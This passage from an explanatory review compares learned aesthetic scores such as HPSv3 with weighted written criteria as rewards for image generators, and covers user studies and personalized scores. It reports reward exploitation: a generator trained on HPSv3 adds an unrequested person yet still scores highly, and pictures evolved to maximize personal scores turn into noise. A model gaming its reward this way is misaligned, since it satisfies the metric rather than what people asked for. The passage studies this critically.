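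score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *p* is one of those probabilities and each *w* is a weight. The computer fits the weights to people's choices in 256 pairs, dropping rules that add little and keeping about 20. It then looks at pairs that the score gets wrong, writes new rules to cover them, and repeats.

This is a weighted sum again, but people's choices set the weights. Using probabilities instead of a yes or no also gives partial credit for a near miss, as Staudek's tolerance margin did for vases.

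The written criteria predicted people's choices in 62.5% of pairs on a benchmark that neither method was trained on, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. This suggests the criteria may generalize slightly better, but with 1,000 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 was clearly more accurate, at 74.0% to 63.9%.

Kao and colleagues also found that training on HPSv3 tends to encourage bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and people. Given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, the generator added a person after 500 training steps on HPSv3, and the picture still got a high score. On a test of whether pictures follow the requested style, training on HPSv3 lowered the generator's score from 87.6 to 81.2, while training on the written criteria raised it to 90.0.

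Thirty people compared pictures from four generators for 20 prompts. The generators were the original, one trained on a preference model, one trained on a simpler list of rules, and one trained on the new criteria. People chose the picture from the generator trained on the new criteria 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Kao and colleagues give a range of 40.7% to 48.9%, but they calculated it as if the 600 votes were independent. Because the study used only 20 prompts, the range for other prompts would be wider.

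The main advantage of the criteria is that people can disagree with them. In one list learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the second-largest weight favors a coherent subject over a chaotic or abstract composition. An artist who makes abstract pictures can read that rule and, if able to change the list, delete it so that the score agrees better with their own taste. The LAION predictor has a similar tendency, but finding it took an audit of thousands of paintings.

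### Scores for one person or one group

Except for the written criteria, these safeguards do little about whose taste the score represents. A generator that never exploits its score may still make pictures that suit an average taste no actual viewer has. Going by Leder and colleagues' figures, even the best single score for abstract art would miss most of what an individual viewer likes.

Abe and colleagues' interview-based system made progress on fit and agreement, but they tested only its predictions, and only on ordinary photographs. They did not test whether such a score would remain reliable when used as a reward.

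A personal score is likely to have too little data. Ban and colleagues repeated their training with preference models that had learned from fewer votes. Even with the checklists to help, the resulting generator beat the original 54% of the time with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with the full set. Hardly anyone will make 10,000 comparisons to improve a picture generator, so a personal score would probably have to adapt a shared one.

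Written criteria might make it practical to fit a score to one person's taste. Kao and colleagues suggest keeping the rules and refitting only their weights when the kind of picture changes, and the same calculation would work for a new person. At 15 seconds each, 256 comparisons take just over an hour. Reference pictures might also work, since Mao and colleagues got similar results with 200 and 1,000 of them, and a person could supply 200 favorites. Neither group tested its method on individual taste.

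A score for each group of viewers would need less data from each person. Güçlütürk and colleagues' participants, for example, had opposite tastes in complexity, so two scores would serve them better than one. Generating varied pictures can also help, even without data on anyone's taste, because someone who dislikes one picture may like another. The rewards for variety in GARDO and in Passaro and colleagues' work may therefore help when viewers disagree, although neither team designed them for that.

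A personal score can still fail when it is maximized. When Ekárt and colleagues evolved pictures to score highly on the formulas that best fitted each person's choices, they often got random noise.
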